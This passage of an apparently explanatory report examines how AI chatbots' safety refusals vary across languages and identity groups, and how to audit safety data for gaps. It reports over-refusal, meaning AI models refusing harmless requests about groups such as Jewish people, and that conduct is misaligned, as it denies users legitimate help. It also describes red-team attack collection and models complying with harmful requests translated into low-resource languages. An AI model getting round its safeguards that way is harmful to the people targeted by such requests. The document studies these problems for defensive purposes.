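| Igbo | about 50% |
| Hausa | about 40% |
| Igala | about 35% |

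With 14 requests per language, a single different answer changes the rate by seven points. The difference between English and Igala is too large to be a likely accident, but the order of the four West African languages could easily change in a repeat. (The paper's "drift" scores are also simple differences. Igala's is 0.55, which is 90% minus 35%, whereas the paper's own formula, $1 - R_L/R_{EN}$, gives 0.61.)

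The English requests were blunt, whereas the others placed the same intent in a local cultural setting, so the test changed more than the language. Faruna reports that Gemini also refused most English requests with a cultural setting, but gives no figures. The software recognised refusals mainly by English phrases, and also counted very short answers as refusals. It would therefore count a long, polite refusal in Yoruba as harmful compliance, which would exaggerate the gap. Faruna documents one harmful answer in each West African language, so the problem is real even if these percentages are unreliable.

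### IndicSafe and the Punjabi refusals

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages and found that some over-refused in languages with relatively little training data. The researchers wrote 500 prompts in English on subjects such as caste, religion and health, including 125 harmless controls, and native speakers translated them. Mistral-7B-v0.2, a small open model, refused 77 of the 125 controls (61.6%) in Punjabi, 30.4% in Bengali and 24% in Odia. One passage in the paper describes the 61.6% as a share of all Punjabi prompts, but the table covers only harmless ones. All the published rates are for South Asian languages, so there is no English figure to compare them with.

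Mistral refuses most harmless questions, and its Punjabi may be too weak for it to distinguish them from harmful ones. Excessive caution is a poor explanation, because GPT-4o, which graded the answers, classed 45.5% of Mistral's answers across all the prompts as unsafe and only 12.9% as safe.

The grading rules make it harder to separate safety from language ability. The researchers told GPT-4o to class factually incorrect answers as unsafe, so a model that got the capital of Kerala wrong could receive the same label as one that encouraged violence. They also cut every answer off at 200 tokens. Many models split Indian scripts into more tokens than English, so answers in those scripts can end early. GPT-4o labelled at least one answer "ambiguous" because it was incomplete.

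A model's answers to the same prompt received the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time. This figure can be low even when most of the labels match, because one different label out of 12 breaks the agreement. If each language independently had an 84% chance of receiving the usual label, all 12 would match about 12% of the time ($0.84^{12}$). Some of the differing labels must also be grading errors, since agreement between GPT-4o and human annotators ranged from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi, where 1 is perfect.

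### Testing both errors in the same model

A fair comparison between languages needs harmful and harmless requests that closely resemble each other. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) built such pairs in *How I Aligned Your Model*. They took harmful English requests and had a model swap the words that made them harmful for placeholders. The model then translated the requests and filled the placeholders with either harmful or harmless words. The harmless versions resemble the rewritten requests that Xue and colleagues used to measure over-refusal, but they exist in up to 60 languages.

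Several current open models showed little or no language gap on harmful requests. Qwen3.5-27B complied with 0.5% of the original English requests and 0.4% of the translated ones. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B complied with none in English and 0.4% in translation, but refused 32% of the harmless versions. Olmo-3.1-32B complied with no harmful requests in English but 13.7% in translation. Llama-3.3-70B complied more often in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%), so models are not always less safe outside English.

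For three smaller models, Neuwinger and colleagues report both errors in English and the average over 43 other languages. They then gave the models further safety training in all 44 languages, first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The second method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), teaches a model to favour the better answer in each pair.

| Model | Harmful compliance, English | Harmful compliance, other languages | Over-refusal, English | Over-refusal, other languages |
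|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 5.0% | 10.5% | 34.1% | 12.5% |
| – after example answers | 4.1% | 2.3% | 9.3% | 14.2% |
| – after DPO as well | 0.6% | 0.5% | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 2.2% | 15.1% | 12.9% | 3.1% |
| – after example answers | 0.9% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 20.2% |
| – after DPO as well | 0.1% | 0.8% | 8.9% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.7% | 10.5% | 8.9% | 7.4% |
| – after example answers | 0.2% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 6.8% |
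| – after DPO as well | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3.0% | 2.6% |

Before the extra training, Apertus and Olmo refused both harmful and harmless requests more often in English. GPT-5.2 may do the same, in which case it would also comply with more harmful requests in Swahili. But a large gap in refusals of harmless requests doesn't necessarily mean a large gap in compliance with harmful ones. A newer version of Apertus refused 44% of the harmless requests in English and 30% in other languages, yet it complied with harmful requests only about two percentage points more often when they were translated.

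The extra training shows that safety data can nearly eliminate a language gap in harmful compliance without a new base model, and can reverse a gap in over-refusal, as it did for Olmo. However, the new data added harmless requests and new kinds of examples as well as new languages, and there was no English-only version of the same size, so the improvement can't be attributed to the languages. The extra training also lowered Apertus's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 63% to 51%.

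Some of the requests labelled harmless may not have been. Native speakers with safety expertise agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels they checked but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, so the over-refusal figures are probably too high.

### How much safety research is in English

There is good evidence that published safety research and data are mostly in English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from major language-technology conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024. English appeared about ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language. Half of the English-only papers did not name the language they studied. In 2024 there were 118 English-only papers and 35 others. This gap had grown every year since 2021, but the others' share, 23%, was about the same as in 2023.

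Two other reviews reached similar conclusions. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) classed 189 of 207 safety studies as entirely or mainly about English. It searched only English-language publications, so it may have missed work in other languages. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which 78.5% of public safety datasets were only in English. In its own sample of multilingual work, only 7.7% of datasets included any language with almost no digital text.

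Published research is an imperfect guide to what companies train on. A company may have large private collections in Swahili, or may use public English data for everything. Yong and colleagues examined 24 leading models with technical reports and found that 20 supported many languages, but only 5 reports described multilingual safety training and red teaming. The other developers may have done such work without reporting it.

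### Changing the language mix

To test whether English-centred data causes the gaps, a researcher has to keep the model fixed and change only the languages in its safety data. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) came close to this in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They took two sizes of Llama 3.1 whose refusals others had disabled and used DPO to train both models to prefer refusals over harmful answers. A model had generated the harmful requests in 12 European languages, with 2,889 training examples in each.

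The table shows harmful compliance after training on different mixes. The high-resource languages, which have plenty of digital text, are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The lower-resource ones are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Safety data | Examples | Small model, high-resource | Small model, lower-resource | Large model, high-resource | Large model, lower-resource |
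|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| High-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Training on English data alone removed most of the harmful compliance in every language, which is strong evidence that refusals transfer. The transfer was uneven for the large model, which still complied with 19.8% of harmful requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, compared with 0.05% in English. Training on all 12 languages reduced the Slovenian and Slovak rates to 1.5% and 0.7%.

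The mix with all 12 languages was also 12 times as large as the English one, so the number of examples could explain part of this improvement, but probably not all of it. Going from English to six high-resource languages multiplied the data by six and reduced the large model's compliance in lower-resource languages from 9.1% to 5.2%. Adding the six lower-resource languages only doubled the data but cut compliance to 0.8%.

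The small model's results contradict this account. It did worse in the lower-resource languages after training on all 12 languages than after training on English alone. Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained it on one language at a time, which keeps the amount of data equal. In seven of the 11 other languages, harmful compliance was lower after English training than after training in the language itself. In Latvian, for example, it was 6.2% after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training. Perhaps a small model learns less from examples in a language it handles poorly. These were apparently single training runs, though, and repeated runs could change which training language does better.

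English training often made the small model stop replying in the user's language, a side effect that the compliance figures don't show. The share of replies in the right language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The experiment also didn't measure refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so some of the mixes that looked safest may have caused the most over-refusal.

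Other models differ in how well refusals learned in some languages carry over to others. According to *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), after training only on high-resource languages, Gemma-2-9B complied with 1.2% of harmful requests in one multilingual test and Qwen3-8B with 5.9%. In another test, Qwen3-8B complied with 23.4%. So even if English data was enough for an old model, a developer can't assume it will be enough for a new one.

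The harms covered by the data may matter as well as its languages. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful prompts and label each harm as global or local. Local harms, such as hostility towards the Badjao, an indigenous group in the Philippines, take cultural or historical knowledge to recognise. About half of the Filipino prompts were local, compared with 19% of the Arabic ones. Training a model on data from six of the languages together reduced its harmful answers by 54.7% overall and by at least 37% in each language. These reductions don't isolate the effect of any one language. Training only on local harms reduced global harms more than training on global harms did.

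### Rival explanations

Languages with little safety data usually also have little ordinary text to train a model on. English makes up 42.6% of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, and Swahili about 0.01%. A model may therefore behave worse in Swahili because it is less proficient in Swahili, however much Swahili abuse data its developer collects. Faruna attributes the order of the West African languages to their share of safety training, but their share of ordinary text would predict much the same order.

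Lucas and colleagues make the strongest case for this explanation. They cite evidence that in low-resource languages, reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, pick the better answer only 49–50% of the time, no better than chance. They argue that safety training added after the initial training on ordinary text therefore can't work in those languages. Neuwinger and colleagues' results contradict this as a general rule. Their extra training reduced Apertus's harmful compliance from 13.9% to 1.4% in Swahili, and from 10.1% to 1.0% in Maltese, which was not among the training languages. In Hausa, which was also left out of the training, compliance fell only from 11.1% to 6.9%. A lack of ordinary text may therefore make safety data less effective in some languages, but not useless.

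Weak language ability can also make a model look safer than it is. In Amharic, Olmo's harmful compliance rose from 5.8% to 23.1% after the extra training, even though Amharic was one of the training languages. This may be because the original model seldom produced a usable answer of any kind in Amharic.

Researchers disagree about whether models fail to recognise harmful requests in these languages or recognise them and answer anyway. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity still distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in lower-resource languages, even when the model rarely refuses the harmful ones. Adding a signal taken from high-resource languages to the activity of Qwen2.5-7B restored many of the missing refusals, although the signal had to be stronger for languages with fewer resources. This suggests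 that the model partly understood the requests but had not learned to connect that understanding to a refusal, as one would expect if safety data were missing. But the internal signal was also weaker in those languages, possibly because the model had seen less text in them. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' internal activity often separated harmful from harmless requests poorly in languages other than English. Its own experiments found that refusal signals transfer better from some languages than others, depending on how well safety training had worked in the source language.

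Poor translation can create a false gap between languages or hide a real one. If a translator garbles a harmful request, a model may give a harmless answer to what looks like nonsense. In IndicSafe, reviewers checked 720 translated prompts and replaced 28 (about 4%), so bad translation is unlikely to explain most of its results. Even accurate translation leaves out local abuse. Neuwinger and colleagues replaced general terms in their translated requests with local groups, institutions and events, and left the rest of the wording unchanged. Models failed about as often as before, but fewer than half of the harmful behaviours that got through were the same in both versions. A developer who only translated an English test would miss many of the failures involving local names.

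Grading may be the hardest problem to rule out. When Neuwinger and colleagues had two other models regrade a sample of answers, agreement with the original grader on harmful requests was 0.53 and 0.59 in English but only 0.31 and 0.42 in low-resource languages. On one of the two test sets, Apertus's harmful compliance was 4.1 points higher in translation than in English according to the original grader, 3.5 points higher according to one of the other graders, and 1.6 points lower according to the third. Olmo's gap of nearly 13 points is less likely to disappear with a different grader, although the regrading did not include Olmo.

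## Refusals across groups: tester-written attacks and what they leave out

A chatbot can also refuse requests about one group of people more readily than requests about another. Some of the data that may cause such differences is public. In 2022 Anthropic published 38,961 conversations in which hired testers tried to make its early chatbots misbehave. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much this data still influences Claude, but other developers have reused it.

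### Who wrote the attacks

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the conversations between November 2021 and June 2022. It hired 324 testers in the United States through two online marketplaces for paid work, 307 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 on Upwork. At each turn the chatbot offered two replies, and the tester picked the more harmful one. Anthropic used these choices to train a model that scores how harmless a reply is, then used the scores to train chatbots.

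About 50 of the 324 testers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, or about 620 each, compared with about 28 for each of the others. By the rule of thumb applied earlier to weighted records, the testers provided no more variety than about 77 people who had all written the same number of attacks. The dataset gives each tester an anonymous number, so developers can at least give less weight to attacks by the most prolific testers.

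Only 115 testers answered a survey about themselves. Of these, 94 were white, 10 were Black, 3 were Asian and 1 was Hispanic. None was under 25, nearly two thirds had a degree, and 106 reported no disability. The survey listed "Hispanic" alongside "White", so some Hispanic testers may have chosen "White". Because the answers were anonymous, Anthropic couldn't check whether testers from different backgrounds wrote different attacks.

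The working conditions also affected what people wrote. Anthropic told testers to stay within their tolerance for upsetting material. This was considerate, but people may avoid writing the kind of abuse that hurts them most, though they may know it better than others do. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned $7.50 to $9.50 per set of five conversations, which rewarded speed. Some reused a template that asked for an insulting term for a group, beginning with a given letter, and changed only the group and the letter.

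### What the attacks left out

Reviewers tagged a random sample of 1,000 attack conversations by topic, giving each up to two of 20 tags. The most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying and cheating, and bullying. Child abuse, self-harm, human trafficking and terrorism were less common. The testers were Americans paid to provoke a chatbot, so these proportions reflect what came to mind for them, which may differ a great deal from what abusers ask for.

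Ganguli and colleagues knew of some gaps in their data. They saw no requests for malicious code, although the models' training data included code. Anthropic's staff had also found that asking a chatbot to play a malevolent character could produce harmful answers, but the published data had no attacks of this kind.

The topic tags don't record which groups the testers attacked. The developers of Aurora-M, an open multilingual language model, looked at this when they selected about 4,000 of the roughly 170,000 instructions in Anthropic's collection for their own refusal data. They judged that the collection had too few examples of caste-based bias and of harms against people who weren't Black. Caste mattered to them partly because their model works in Hindi. They added instructions about Dalits and Shudras (groups at or near the bottom of the caste hierarchy), Jews and "brown people", including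 a question about whether Dalits are criminals.

The additions were small. They belong to a subset of 565 items, and most or all of the others in it came from the instructions already selected. Another 157 items, some in languages other than English, deal with local laws and customs. About 70% of the instructions in the dataset still came from Anthropic's collection, so Aurora-M inherited many of the original testers' choices. Its makers also chose topics from a US executive order on AI, which the government has since rescinded. They sensibly judged from the data that some groups had too few examples, but they did not base that judgement on how often people attack each group.

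### Whether later datasets fill the gaps

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024, and is the source of the previous section's count of English-only datasets. Only one of the 144 was exclusively in Hindi.

Of the 59 datasets published in 2024, 34 (58%) took some or all of their content from older ones, up from 10 of 43 (23%) the year before. One of them, QHarm, consists entirely of prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. Several datasets that look independent can therefore lack the same kind of abuse because a few dozen American testers left it out. A developer who combines these datasets gets more records but not necessarily more kinds of abuse.

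Models wrote all the prompts in another 21 of the 102 datasets published since 2023, and very few datasets contain ordinary users' conversations with chatbots. Templates make it easy to name more groups. HolisticBias, for example, combines 26 sentence templates with about 600 descriptions of people to make 459,800 test cases. But changing the group named in a sentence doesn't produce abuse that only makes sense against one group, such as an insult based on a caste's traditional occupation.

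Röttger and colleagues sort the datasets into categories such as "bias" and "broad safety", which are too general to show whether anyone has filled the gaps on caste or disability. IndicSafe, the set of South Asian prompts described in the previous section, covers caste but is meant for testing models. That is typical of the field, since developers intended 112 of the 144 datasets in the review only for evaluation.

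### Toxic requests about 41 groups

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models protect some groups better than others. They took 800 harmful requests that could target any group, such as one for an essay on why members of a group shouldn't hold important jobs in technology. They inserted the names of 41 groups, defined by gender, sexual orientation, religion or nationality, into each request and sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Because all the requests were harmful, a lower refusal rate for one group means the models complied with more harmful requests about that group.

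All the models refused requests about Jews and Muslims more often than requests about other religious groups, and refused requests about Taoists least often. Among nationalities, requests about Mexicans always had one of the three highest refusal rates, while requests about Americans, Canadians and the French had some of the lowest. Llama and Gemini complied least often with attacks on transgender people and most often with attacks on men and women in general. GPT-4o had no statistically significant gender gap ($p = 0.087$).

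Khorramrouz and Levy plot the rates in charts but describe them mainly through rankings and significance tests, which give little indication of how large the gaps are. With 800 requests per group, a difference of about five percentage points between two groups would be statistically significant. The rankings of full refusals are fairly reliable because the grading software recognised full refusals well. It was much worse at distinguishing full compliance from compliance with a disclaimer.

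The researchers also tried 24 combinations of groups, using 400 of the templates for each. When they added a transgender identity to a nationality or religion that seldom drew refusals, the refusal rate often rose substantially. One protected identity could therefore be enough to make a model more cautious.

Selection bias could explain these results. American testers asked to write something offensive would probably think of Mexicans or Jews before Taoists or Canadians. But Llama also had high refusal rates for Ethiopians and Congolese. Such testers probably rarely mention either group, so Llama may have generalised from attacks on Black people.

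Developers may also have wanted unequal protection, because a joke about the French usually does less damage than the same joke about a persecuted minority. The experiment didn't measure how harmful each answer was. A better test would include a persecuted group that American testers rarely think of, such as Dalits, but none of the 41 groups was a caste. If models protected Dalits poorly, greater concern for vulnerable groups couldn't explain it.

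### The claim about disabled people

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured harmful compliance and over-refusal in 21 open models, though its tables list 22. It used four sets of English prompts. The largest, ToxiGen, contains about 251,000 machine-written statements about 13 groups, half toxic and half harmless. Two of the tested models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, also graded the answers, including their own.

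The evidence of over-refusal is strong for some models. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos, compared with 8.6% of all harmless ToxiGen prompts. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to a statement by someone proud to be Jewish. These refusals resemble the errors on identity words in OpenAI's moderation classifier and GPT-5.2's refusals in English. But Llama-3.3-70B refused only 2% of the harmless ToxiGen prompts, and Mistral-7B only 1.3%.

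Hasan and Biswas also conclude that models protect disabled people much less well than racial and religious groups. Their results clearly support this for only one model. The table shows harmful compliance with toxic ToxiGen prompts for six of the models.

| Model | Mental disability | Physical disability | Jewish | Muslim | Black | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 8.99% | 3.95% | 3.69% | 3.95% | 3.00% | 4.58% |
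| Silma-9B | 3.14% | 2.47% | 2.69% | 2.20% | 2.91% | 3.65% |
| Jais-7B | 2.52% | 2.08% | 2.54% | 1.37% | 2.00% | 3.80% |
| Teuken-7B | 0.83% | 0.48% | 0.98% | 0.44% | 1.01% | 0.85% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.05% | 0.08% | 0.59% | 0.15% | 0.30% | 0.13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.06% | 0.07% | 0.19% | 0.04% | 0.15% | 0.20% |

Airavata, an Indian model, complied with 9% of attacks on people with mental disabilities and at most 5.7% of attacks on any other group. Each group had roughly 9,000 toxic prompts, so chance can't explain that difference. DeepSeek-R1-7B, however, complied less often with attacks on the two disability groups than with attacks on any of the other 11. Four models, including Silma, Jais and Llama-3.1-8B, complied most often with attacks on women.

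Many of the other differences are too small to trust. A rate of 0.05% is about five answers, and the two graders often disagreed about what counted as harmful, though they agreed closely on over-refusal. One put Llama-3.1-8B's overall harmful compliance on ToxiGen at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. A manual check of 50 disagreements doesn't settle which grader was better. The human reviewer reportedly agreed with one grader 47 times and with the other 41 times, which is impossible if the graders disagreed in all 50 cases.

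Hasan and Biswas suggest that safety datasets concentrate on race and religion and contain too few attacks on disabled people, though they acknowledge that they can't verify this. It may be true of Airavata's data, but it explains little about the models in general, because most of them don't have the gap.

### Adjusting for how often each group appears in toxic prompts

The raw refusal rate for prompts about a group depends partly on how many of those prompts are toxic. Suppose a model refuses 60% of toxic prompts and 5% of harmless ones, whichever group they mention. If 70% of the prompts about one group are toxic, the model refuses 43.5% of them overall. If only 30% of the prompts about another group are toxic, it refuses 21.5%. The model appears twice as cautious about the first group, although it treats both the same.

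To correct for this, Hasan and Biswas calculate what each group's refusal rate would be if its prompts had the same mix of toxic and harmless as the whole test. They then subtract the result from the raw rate:

$$\Delta_g = r_g - \left(r_{g,\text{toxic}}\,P_{\text{toxic}} + r_{g,\text{harmless}}\,P_{\text{harmless}}\right)$$

Here $r_g$ is the raw refusal rate for group $g$, and $r_{g,\text{toxic}}$ and $r_{g,\text{harmless}}$ are its refusal rates on toxic and harmless prompts. $P_{\text{toxic}}$ and $P_{\text{harmless}}$ are the shares of each kind of prompt in the whole test. In the example, if half of all prompts are toxic, both groups have an adjusted rate of 32.5%, and $\Delta_g$ is +11 points for one and −11 for the other.

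So $\Delta_g$ measures how much the mix of prompts distorts the raw rate. A caption in the paper instead describes positive values as a sign that the model over-protects the group. By that reading, the model in the example would favour one group by 11 points, though it favours neither.

The adjustment makes little difference on ToxiGen, where the largest value in the paper's table is 1.16 points. (The text gives 2.16 for Teuken, but the highest value in the table for that model is 0.88.) The over-refusal and harmful-compliance rates quoted above don't need the adjustment, because each uses only harmless or only toxic prompts. They could still be misleading if the toxic prompts about one group are cruder than those about another, and neither method corrects for that.

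### Questions about faces

Some models also refuse at different rates depending on who is in a picture. In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) showed six models computer-generated images of people from five ethnic groups, with 10 images per group. Each model answered 10 neutrally worded questions 10 times for each image, which gave 1,000 answers per group from each model.

Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of the questions about Asian people and 35.4% of those about Black people. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of the questions about Asian people and 49.1% of those about Middle Eastern people. The other four models refused at most 2.2% of the questions about any group.

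The 1,000 answers concern only 10 images, so they are less informative than 1,000 independent answers would be. If a model refused every question about some images and none about the others, Qwen2-VL's 15-point gap would amount to a difference of one or two images. But the gaps persisted when Liao and colleagues repeated the test with 10 real photographs per group, so unusual images are an unlikely explanation.

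The gap is in over-refusal, at least for questions about what is visible in the picture. Other questions prompted the model to guess at someone's character from their face, and refusing those is reasonable. LLaVA-NeXT, one of the models that almost always answered, linked a Black person's skin tone and facial symmetry to personal qualities. The definition of refusal was also broad. On average, about half of Qwen2-VL's refusals were safety disclaimers, and only about a quarter were explicit refusals.

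### Linking a gap to known training data

None of these three studies examined the safety data behind the models. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) examined HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset closely related to the published red-team conversations. Developers have used it to train more than 200 models. Part of it contains requests for ordinary help, and the rest contains attempts to provoke harmful answers. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the attacks, while "old", "young" and "American" are more common in the requests for help.

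The researchers took three small, older models with little or no safety training and trained each in three ways: on the ordinary requests alone, on the full dataset, and on the full dataset minus every prompt containing any of 50 identity terms. They then tested refusals on XSTest, which contains harmless and harmful prompts.

| Model | Prompts | Ordinary requests only | Full dataset | Without identity terms |
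|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Harmless | 0.1% | 33.7% | 23.2% |
| GPT-2 large | Harmful | 0.1% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | Harmless | 0.1% | 26.0% | 21.4% |
| OPT 2.7B | Harmful | 1.0% | 62.5% | 59.3% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Harmless | 0.1% | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Harmful | 1.4% | 44.2% | 39.3% |

To compare groups, Chehbouni and colleagues inserted each of the 50 identity terms into 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination and collected 25 answers to each. After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 refused 92% of the supposedly harmless prompts about African Americans and 88% of those about Hispanic people, but 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". Removing the identity terms from the training data lowered the refusal rate for almost every term.

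This is good evidence that the make-up of the data contributed to over-refusal, because the researchers changed the data and kept the base model the same. It is weaker evidence of the size of that contribution. Removing prompts also made the dataset smaller, and the researchers didn't test removing the same number at random. Refusals of harmful prompts fell too, so part of the effect may be that the models became less cautious in general. In GPT-2 and OPT, refusals fell by a larger proportion for harmless prompts than for harmful ones, which suggests that the identity terms had some effect of their own, but Pythia's results don't fit this pattern.

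The very high refusal rates for some groups also call for caution, because some of XSTest's harmless prompts describe real discrimination against invented groups. If the researchers replaced an invented group with African Americans, the prompt may have become harmful. Both terms went into the same sentences, so this can't explain the gap between African Americans and older people, although the same sentence may be less offensive about age than about race.

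Poor training answers may also have raised the refusal rates. The team read 4,200 of the replies that Anthropic's workers had preferred as less harmful. Only 11.8% were proper refusals or helpful explanations of the harm, while 44.5% were useless, for instance because the model hadn't understood the request, and 43.7% were still harmful. A model trained on these replies may learn to apologise for not understanding, and software that searches for "I'm sorry" would count this as a refusal.

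HH-RLHF's attacks mention Jewish people frequently, but Aurora-M's developers could still have been right to add more such attacks. Suppose 100 attacks and 20 ordinary requests mention Jewish people. The 100 attacks may be too few to teach a model the many forms of antisemitism. But because 83% of the mentions are in attacks, the model may also learn to treat the word "Jewish" as a warning sign. It could then comply with some antisemitic requests and refuse harmless ones about Jewish people. Adding more attacks without more harmless examples would make the over-refusal worse.

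Chehbouni and colleagues compared groups only on over-refusal, which is half of this account. To test the other half, a researcher could train models on two copies of the data, one missing every attack on a particular group and the other missing the same number of other attacks, and then compare how often the models comply with new attacks on that group.

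## How to audit whether safety data is representative

Companies and regulators could check safety data for selection bias with methods that survey statisticians and human rights researchers already use. It is unclear whether any AI company has done a complete audit of this kind, so the company and figures in the example below are invented. The company uses an archive of 12,000 records in ten languages to train its chatbot to refuse requests for help carrying out scams. An auditor has to find out which scams are missing from the archive and whether the chatbot handles them worse as a result.

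### Describing the archive

The auditor starts by writing down the target population, which here is every request for help with a scam that people sent to the chatbot in 2026, in any of the ten languages, including requests through the API. Each attempt counts once, whether or not it succeeded and however much money was at stake. The auditor leaves out messages between fraudsters on a forum when comparing proportions, though they may still be useful for training.

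Next, the auditor records each item's source, language, targeted group and tactic. The company's four sources are flagged traffic, user reports, a threat intelligence vendor and hired testers. The auditor sorts the scams into six tactics, such as fake loans, and four groups of victims, such as job seekers. The auditor also notes how heavily the collectors sampled each source, and which records are copies, translations or rewordings of others. If 3,000 of the 12,000 records are versions of the same 50 messages, the archive is much less varied than 12,000 separate messages would be. When the auditor doesn't know an item's language or group, they should enter "unknown", because a guess could hide a gap in the data.

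Ten languages, six tactics and four groups make 240 combinations, or cells. Suppose 96 of them are empty. Some of these scams may not exist, and others may be so rare that even a fair sample would probably miss them. If a cell accounts for one in 4,000 scam requests, a random sample of 12,000 requests would include three on average, but none about 5% of the time ($e^{-3}$). If it accounts for one in 12,000, the sample would include none 37% of the time. An empty cell is therefore a reason to look for other evidence, such as complaints to banks or police in the countries concerned. The auditor also has to fix the categories before counting, because a finer grid has more empty cells.

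Some cells may be empty because people had a reason to stay out of the data. In *Who Is Missing From the Data?*, Patrick Ball, a statistician who studies state violence, describes an example from South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which he worked with in 1996. Leaders of the Inkatha Freedom Party, whose conflict with the African National Congress killed more than 18,000 people, discouraged their supporters from giving statements. Inkatha members came forward in large numbers only in the last weeks, after commissioners warned that they would otherwise be ineligible for compensation. They gave over 8,000 statements in all, more than a third of the total. Anyone who had analysed the records a few months earlier could have concluded that Inkatha's supporters had suffered much less than they had. A company's user reports could have a similar gap if some communities distrust the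 company.

### Sampling traffic with unequal probabilities

To find out which scams people attempt, the auditor needs a random sample of conversations, much like HateDay's sample of tweets. But if 0.03% of conversations are scam requests, a random sample of 20,000 will contain only about six. Six cases are compatible with a prevalence from about 0.01% to 0.07%, and are far too few to compare ten languages.

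The auditor can get more out of the same 20,000 labels by sampling some conversations more heavily than others and recording the probabilities. The company's existing classifier first scores all 10 million conversations from one month. The auditor divides them into three groups by score and samples most heavily from the group with the highest scores. If the auditor selected conversation $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, it stands for $1/\pi_i$ conversations, so the estimated number of scams in language $g$ is

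$$\hat{T}_g = \sum_{i \in g} \frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

where the sum runs over the scams that people found in that language. This is the same correction as the one for known inclusion probabilities, but this time the auditor chose the probabilities and doesn't have to guess them. The table shows the results for English and Swahili.

| Classifier score | Conversations | Labelled | Each counts as | English scams found | Swahili scams found |
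|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 25,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 285 | 15 |
| Middle | 375,000 | 7,500 | 50 | 8 | 10 |
| Low | 9,600,000 | 7,500 | 1,280 | 0 | 0 |

Without weights, Swahili's share of the scams would be 25 out of 318, or 8%. With weights, the English total is $285 \times 5 + 8 \times 50 = 1{,}825$ and the Swahili total is $15 \times 5 + 10 \times 50 = 575$, which makes Swahili's share 24%. The weighted share is higher because the classifier is worse at recognising Swahili scams, so a larger share of them have middling scores, where each case represents 50 conversations. The estimate is rough, since ten conversations supply most of the Swahili total, but its whole 95% interval (about 14% to 34%) is above the unweighted 8%.

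Suppose only 2% of the archive's English and Swahili records are in Swahili. By the inclusion formula, an English scam request was then about 15 times as likely to enter the archive as a Swahili one.

These estimates assume that none of the low-scoring conversations are scams. Scams in this group are the most important ones to find, and the sample is poor evidence that there are none. By a standard rule of thumb, finding no cases among $n$ items is compatible with a rate of up to $3/n$. Here that rate would mean up to 3,840 low-scoring scams, more than the 2,400 in the other two groups combined.

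A language model could read a million of the low-scoring conversations, and people could then check everything it flagged and a random sample of the rest. The model's reading would cost about $490 at the price Anthropic reported for Clio. But the model may miss fake loans described in a local expression it can't interpret, however many conversations it reads.

### Estimating what every source missed

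A sample of traffic can only include conversations that the company keeps and is allowed to read. Capture-recapture can estimate the number of scam operators (people or groups who run scams), including those outside the sample, provided they could have appeared in another source. The auditor counts operators in this step because two sources seldom record the same message but may both record the same operator.

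Suppose flagged traffic leads the company to 200 English-language operators, the vendor separately identifies 150 who used the chatbot, and 30 are on both lists. The company caught 30 of the vendor's 150, or 20%. If it also caught 20% of all operators, its 200 are a fifth of the total:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A \, n_B}{n_{AB}} = \frac{200 \times 150}{30} = 1{,}000$$

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the lengths of the two lists and $n_{AB}$ is the number of operators on both. Together the lists contain 320 operators, so the other 680, or 68%, are on neither. The 95% interval for the total is roughly 700 to 1,300.

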